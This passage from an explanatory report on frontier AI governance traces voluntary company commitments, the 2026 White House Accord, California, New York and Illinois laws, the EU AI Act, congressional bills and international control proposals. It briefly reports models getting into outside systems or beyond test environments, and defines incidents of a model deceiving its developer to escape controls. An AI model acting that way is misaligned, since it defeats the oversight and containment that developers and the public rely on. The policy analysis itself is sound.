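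### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

At first, the idea spread much as METR had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies of their own. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had each agreed to write a safety policy. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

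This group was wider than the one at Bletchley, although neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the original list. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held about nine months later, in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments. The second and fourth of the eight numbered paragraphs are the most important.

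In the second paragraph of the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. They also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples, and check how close their models were to crossing them. In the fourth paragraph, they agreed to continue developing a model, or release it, only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no protection could keep the risk that low, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

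This is an if-then commitment, and it is stricter than METR's in one respect, since it makes no exception for a company whose rivals rush ahead. It covers both development and release, so a company could not keep an intolerably dangerous model for its own use.

But the companies kept control of nearly everything else. Each would choose its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and decide whether its own protections were good enough. A company that set a very high threshold might never have to stop, and one that found its threshold inconvenient could change its approach as long as it publicly explained why. A footnote says that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold, but the agreement doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing this.

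The definition of frontier AI left another gap, because it covered only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Several signatories were well behind the leaders and could argue that the commitments did not apply to anything they were building. This matters for safety because a model that was at the frontier two years ago may still be dangerous if misused.

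Companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They would tell governments more than they told the public. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing their models, so a company could comply by reporting that none were. Companies faced no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

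The people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected different things from them. Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national laws. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wanted international agreement on the "red lines" that companies would now set. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Of the company executives the British government quoted, only IBM's Christina Montgomery, who had opposed a new AI agency a year earlier, called for regulation.

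The next day, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, including the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without protections, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Thresholds set by governments would have closed the largest gap in the companies' promises, which let a company choose a threshold it never expected to reach.

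### Whether the companies kept their promises

The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. By early 2025, a dozen companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Only Anthropic had done so by September 2023. Several signatories, however, missed the deadline.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identified, measured and reduced risks, and how it assigned responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52 per cent.

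SaferAI asked for much more than the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. But SaferAI also found that most companies had not specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. It is difficult to see how a company can keep its Seoul promise to stop at a threshold it has not defined.

The best-known complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind had released without first giving it to the British institute. The company published the model's first safety document about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company said it was honouring them.

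Both sides can make a case from the agreement's wording. Google had promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but the agreement set no date for the report. Google had also promised to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", which doesn't clearly require it to give a model to a government before release. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the agreement's purpose, since people used the model for weeks without being able to see what Google had found. But no court or agency had the power to interpret that purpose, so it was hard to enforce, and Google lost only some goodwill.

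METR had expected regulators to learn what to fix from problems like these. A legislator reading the Seoul text in 2025 could have seen that a law needed a publication date and someone to decide whether a company had complied. In that limited sense the policies did serve as drafts, and they considerably influenced the state laws that now require developers to publish safety protocols. The federal government instead asked for new voluntary promises.

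### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or gone beyond their test environments. Some of the industry's leaders, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

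The six companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and give the results to an independent committee of the board. Five of the six had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so their promises then can be compared with those they made two years later.

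| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 companies from several continents | Six American companies |
| Intolerable risk | Each company sets thresholds and explains them | No threshold in any of the four layers |
| Duty to stop | No development or release if protections cannot keep risk below the threshold | Companies must fix problems; no layer requires them to stop |
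| Risks named | "Severe risks", which companies define | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that access systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | A team checks that controls work |
| Outside checks | Consider outside test results "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Board | No specific duty | An independent committee oversees the work |
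| Publication | A public framework and reports on carrying it out, with exceptions | No duty in any of the four layers |
| Deadline | Framework due by the French summit | None at signing |
| Enforcement | None | None announced |

The Accord has stronger checks than the Seoul commitments, which let a company decide that no outsider needed to look at its work. Each signatory of the Accord must hire an outside auditor. Managers will also find it harder to ignore a board committee that receives the auditor's report directly. The clause about models gaining access to other systems covers a danger that became real after 2024, and it applies during training, when outsiders usually know least about a model.

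But the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts to misuse its model for biological weapons, and it catches half, the controls are operating as intended, although few people would call the model safe. The Seoul commitments at least asked companies to compare the remaining risk with a limit. The Accord's four layers contain no such comparison and no if-then commitment, so an auditor who found a serious danger would have no agreed point at which to tell the company to stop.

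Karnofsky's argument had not allowed for this outcome. Political support for federal regulation remained too weak to pass a law, and the industry's standards lost the conditional pause that was supposed to make them valuable when no law could pass. Signing the Accord did not cancel the companies' earlier promises, and several still had policies of their own. But the Accord gave future legislators less to copy on the central question of when a company must pause.

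Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei both called it a start, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The Accord says, however, that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards.

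The deadlines came on 3 December, after officials met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

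These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. The public will be able to see in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor. It may wait much longer to learn whether the controls work because, as Stan pointed out, the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

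## 2024: the California bill SB 1047 and the laws that came after it

While companies were making voluntary promises in Seoul, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have made similar promises enforceable. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. By the end of August it had passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a state law could bind them without Congress. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

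### Which models the bill covered

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, took on a developer's duties for the resulting model.

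The cost condition protected smaller companies, but it would also have loosened the law over time as computing became cheaper. If an A100 chip rents for a dollar an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 operations, and a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million. If the price of computing fell to a quarter of that, the same run would cost about $56 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A state agency was to update the operation counts every year from 2027, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

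The bill covered "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last category covered the alignment researchers' main fear. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

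### What a developer would have had to do

The duties followed the life of a model.

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's Attorney General.
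2. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. It had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place.
3. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in that way.
4. Afterwards, the developer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days and then every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

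A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that others had downloaded, so a company could still publish a model's weights. But the developer's tests had to account for what others might do to the model later, including removing its safeguards. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model and be able to shut down those customers' work.

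The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the developer to change what it was doing.

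Much depended on what counted as "reasonable care". The California Legislature listed several things for a court to consider, including whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. That comparison could have raised standards gradually, because once one lab adopted a better test, the others would have found it harder to defend not using it. The comparison would have worked less well if every lab was careless in the same way.

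### Between a licence and a promise

SB 1047 would have given the lab more discretion over Heron, the hypothetical model that a regulator refused to license. The lab would not have needed permission to train it. If tests had revealed the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, the bill would have prohibited its release, but the lab itself would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. If the lab had released Heron anyway, the Attorney General might not have received its statement of compliance until a month later. The state would then have had to persuade a court to intervene.

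Unlike a licensing system, SB 1047 left the state's decision until after the public was exposed to a model. But the bill went well beyond self-regulation, because a court could find a company's threshold unreasonable. A company could not make a release lawful by setting a very high threshold, as it could under the Seoul commitments.

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more power. The first required developers to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. To make that determination, a developer had to reasonably believe that the model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. The March version also created a state body to oversee frontier models,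 according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Legislators removed the determination and, in August, the proposed Frontier Model Division. They kept a nine-member board whose main job was to approve regulations such as new thresholds. The August amendments also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, and limited when the Attorney General could seek penalties before harm occurred.

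These changes made the bill easier to pass but harder to enforce early. A specialised division might have noticed a weak protocol within weeks, whereas the Attorney General's office would have received the same document while having many other laws to enforce. Readers who had complained in 2023 that penalties after a catastrophe were useless could have said the same of this bill, although a court could still have ordered a developer to improve before anything went wrong.

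### The letters for and against

In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it required no licence, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. Bengio and Hinton had asked governments in October 2023 to be ready to license exceptionally capable models, so their support for SB 1047 was a compromise to get a binding law.

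Anthropic took longer to decide. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so detailed rules from a new state agency might waste effort. It preferred a law that let companies choose their own precautions and held them responsible if a catastrophe followed. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain. He thought the bill would make companies adopt safety policies and be honest about them, and give them a reason to find out how to prevent harm.

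OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when lawmakers proposed it. They had a point, though Altman had asked for a federal agency and could say he still wanted one. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

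Among people who took the risk of extinction seriously, few opposed the bill outright. Its best-known academic critics, such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, were more worried about open models and university research than about extinction. Li argued that developers would stop sharing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. The bill did not ban open release, but its testing requirements would have been harder to meet for a model anyone could modify, so her concern was reasonable for the few models above the threshold.

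Anthropic's letter was better evidence of what a frontier lab would accept than the 2023 white paper, which expressed only its writers' personal views. However, the letter was evidence about a weak version of regulation, because Anthropic supported the bill only after legislators had removed the agency and most of the penalties that could apply before a disaster.

### The veto and its reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and not by the risk of how people used them. He warned that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

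He was partly right. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had no such threshold. The state agency could not have corrected this, because it could lower the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum. But this was a reason to add smaller models to the bill, since leaving the largest models unregulated did nothing to make people safer from the small ones.

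Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. This objection is weaker because, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out, a developer often can't see how people use a general-purpose model. The bill's duties concerned only critical harm, and a developer whose tests found no way for its model to cause such harm would have had to do little more than document those tests.

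His third reason was that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on the rules. In their June 2025 report, they supported transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Newsom's first reason for the veto is hard to accept at face value, because exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only above 10^26 operations and sets no lower threshold for biological models. Its heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature even acknowledges in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may need another law if they do. The two bills differed most in how much they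 demanded of companies. Newsom may have sincerely disliked the threshold in 2024, but he later signed a milder law that used it.

### What researchers took from the veto

Wiener said that, after the veto, companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Newsom's explanation made no sense. He argued that rules on particular uses would burden small businesses and do nothing to stop the most capable models from causing human extinction. The campaigning arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had sponsored the bill. Hendrycks was disappointed but thought the fight had brought AI safety into mainstream politics.

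A month after the veto, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish safety policies like its own and to tell the truth about whether they were following them. It also wanted governments to encourage companies to write good policies. These proposals were less demanding than SB 1047 and close to what California passed the next year.

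By April 2026, when Anthropic's eighteen months ended, California's new law was in force and New York had finished amending its own, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

### The European rules

The European Union had already passed a binding law, the AI Act. Under it, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw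 or recall a model.

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission had experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Bengio was one of the chairs. A company can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or it can comply another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

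The Code's chapter on safety and security covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must set criteria for how much it will accept, including risk levels defined by a model's capabilities. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must reduce them first, and may have to keep the model off the market or withdraw it. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and normally bring in outside evaluators.

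Some people argue that researchers therefore already have the rule they wanted, because a signatory to the Code may not proceed when the risk is unacceptable. The wording supports their argument, since it closely resembles the strictest promise from Seoul, and companies now use the Code to help them comply with a law that carries large fines. The Code is also stricter than anything in force in an American state.

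But the company still writes the criteria, as it did under the Seoul commitments. An important advantage over Seoul is that the Commission can challenge weak criteria, since the Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. How much the Code forbids will depend on whether the Commission has the expertise and political support to make those challenges. The rules also apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a lab that kept a powerful model for its own use in California might avoid them.

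### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature based SB 53 on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its protections are adequate and secures its unreleased models. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. This partly meets the hope in 2023 that officials would know about dangerous models before their release.

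SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, even if another company trained the original model. This settles how to count a model trained in two separate runs, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule had left unclear. Its definition of a catastrophe covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is broader than SB 1047's, but it raises the figure for property damage to $1 billion.

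California now requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no injury or damage results. Researchers had worried about such behaviour for years.

SB 53's strongest provision requires a company to "comply with" its own framework. This makes a once-voluntary safety policy enforceable, and a company that misleads the public about following it breaks the law. But the company can change the policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The lab that trained Heron could therefore release it legally if its framework allowed this, or if it weakened the framework first. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, according to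 BillTrack50, whereas the EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $10 billion up to $300 million.

New York's legislature tried to go further with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

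The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The act no longer bars a release, but it keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. That rulemaking power could matter more than the initial duties if the department hires people who understand the technology.

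Illinois revived another part of SB 1047, its audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

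| Law | Disclosure | Minimum standard | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Published protocol and audit reports; incidents within 72 hours | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | No release or wider use at unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act and Code | Mostly to the EU's AI Office | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Code signatories may not proceed at unacceptable risk; Commission can restrict or recall |
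| SB 53 (California) | Published framework and risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Company must follow its own framework | No ban on release |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Similar to California; incidents within 72 hours | Company must follow its own framework | No ban on release |
| Illinois | Similar to California | Company must follow its own framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | No ban on release |

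Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed it. A company can now use almost the same procedures in all three states, which makes the laws cheaper to obey and harder to attack as a confusing patchwork. New York and Illinois also followed California in leaving out a release ban.

### Congress in 2025 and early 2026

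For much of 2025, Congress was closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing its own. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had put licensing first in their 2023 framework, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers above a compute threshold to let the Energy Department test their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

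In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that it did too little to justify overriding state laws.

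Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act in July. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that they had gone from draft to bill in only seven weeks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with company size. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to give a licensed outside evaluator access to their records at any time. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

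The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to a court. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the White House's existing practice of pressing companies to hold back models.

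The evaluators' standard was weaker than it looked. They would ask whether a company had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that the prospect of new medicines justified a considerable chance of disaster. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company could not use a model's benefits to excuse crossing its own threshold.

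Other bills revived ideas from 2023. In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill that would let companies agree to delay high-risk models without fear of breaking antitrust law, much as Muehlhauser had suggested. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides described another that would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how much AI systems were contributing to the development of their successors.

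### September 2026

Pressure on Congress increased suddenly in September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and technology shares fell worldwide, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

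John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was already working on a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published a text. It would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state laws. The duty of care resembled the one in SB 1047, which Congress had shown little interest in copying two years earlier.

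Twenty organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and several individuals wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September with stricter demands. The signatories, who included Kokotajlo and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. They argued that companies had lost the right to write their own rules, a clear rejection of the approach behind SB 53.

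The Republican leadership was unmoved. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police" and that Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The House, however, was about to leave until after the November election. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek immediate approval for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold that anything broader would be impossible before the election (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

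On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill (Everett, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A bill to give the government 45 days' access to new models also stopped in the Senate that day. It appears to be the bill Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pursuing after a Republican objected to it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump and the company leaders signed the White House Accord the same day.

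Anthropic was also circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. Requiring an imminent catastrophe was a much stricter standard for intervention than a court's judgement of "unreasonable" risk, which Anthropic had accepted in 2024.

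### The bills of December 2026

The proposals became stronger after the election. By 4 December, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress or in draft, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. Trahan had removed a provision that would have done so from the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally sponsored.

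Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023. Independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

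The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or how much computing and other resources were used to develop them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. This provision is the most relevant in any of the bills to researchers who wanted a law to allow more time for alignment work, because it could slow development before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

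The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. It would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, that would be the middle of 2028.

Congress does not appear to have voted on any of the three. The Democrats take control in January, which should make a vote more likely. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

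## International limits: what was proposed and what the summits produced

None of the bills before Congress could stop a lab in another country from training a dangerous model for its own use. Researchers who feared extinction had long seen this problem, and in 2023 and 2024 they and others drafted several proposals for binding international agreements. Most of the proposals defined clearly what would be limited but gave much less detail about states that refused to take part.

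### Inspectors on the nuclear model

On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman testified to the Senate, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI post about AI far more capable than AGI. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model.

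The founders thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could begin by voluntarily doing some of what the agency might later require, and individual countries could then make it law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

The founders also suggested two stronger measures: governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. A yearly limit would have given alignment researchers the extra time they wanted, but the founders didn't explain how anyone would measure the growth. They did not want to stop development altogether, and thought that doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

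The post named no penalty for a state that turned inspectors away. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. All five want to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they have some reason to cooperate. They share no such interest in AI, and the two leading developers, the United States and China, could each veto action against itself. Quartz pointed to another weakness in the IAEA model, since North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors and eventually left it.

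### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would deal mainly with governments. It would certify countries against minimum standards, while each country's own regulator inspected its companies. They expected this to reassure countries with frontier labs, which would not want foreign inspectors to learn their companies' secrets.

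The proposed international limits on AI were modeled on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If a country falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban its airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants access to the largest markets has to take the standards seriously.

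The organisation might require each country to license AI models trained with more than perhaps 10^24 operations, companies that used more than a set amount of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre owners would have to account for every such chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers.

Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation refuse to certify any country that let its companies train frontier models without licences. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods that relied on that country's AI and stop selling it advanced chips. The paper suggested requiring countries to adopt these bans in order to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to the others. If the bans were already in national law, punishment would happen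 by default and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

Trager and colleagues' plan was the most complete answer anyone gave in 2023 to the problem of countries refusing to join. It also had some evidence behind it, since research had found that treaties linked to trade were more likely to work. But the plan covered only civilian AI, so a government could still train any system in a military laboratory. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the stricter version of the scheme could collapse if one important market left. A country with a huge home market and its own chip industry would lose the least from being excluded.

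The plan also depended on national laws that did not yet exist. Trager and colleagues thought the leading AI countries would probably introduce licensing, or something close to it, in the coming years, along with liability for harm. The new organisation would then have had national rules to harmonise, but the United States never introduced licensing.

### One laboratory, or one ceiling

Some people wanted to take the most powerful systems out of private hands. In April 2023, two months before becoming head of Britain's AI taskforce, Ian Hogarth described such a plan in the Financial Times. Researchers would build the most advanced AI in a single, highly secure facility, which he called the Island, and all other attempts to build it would be illegal.

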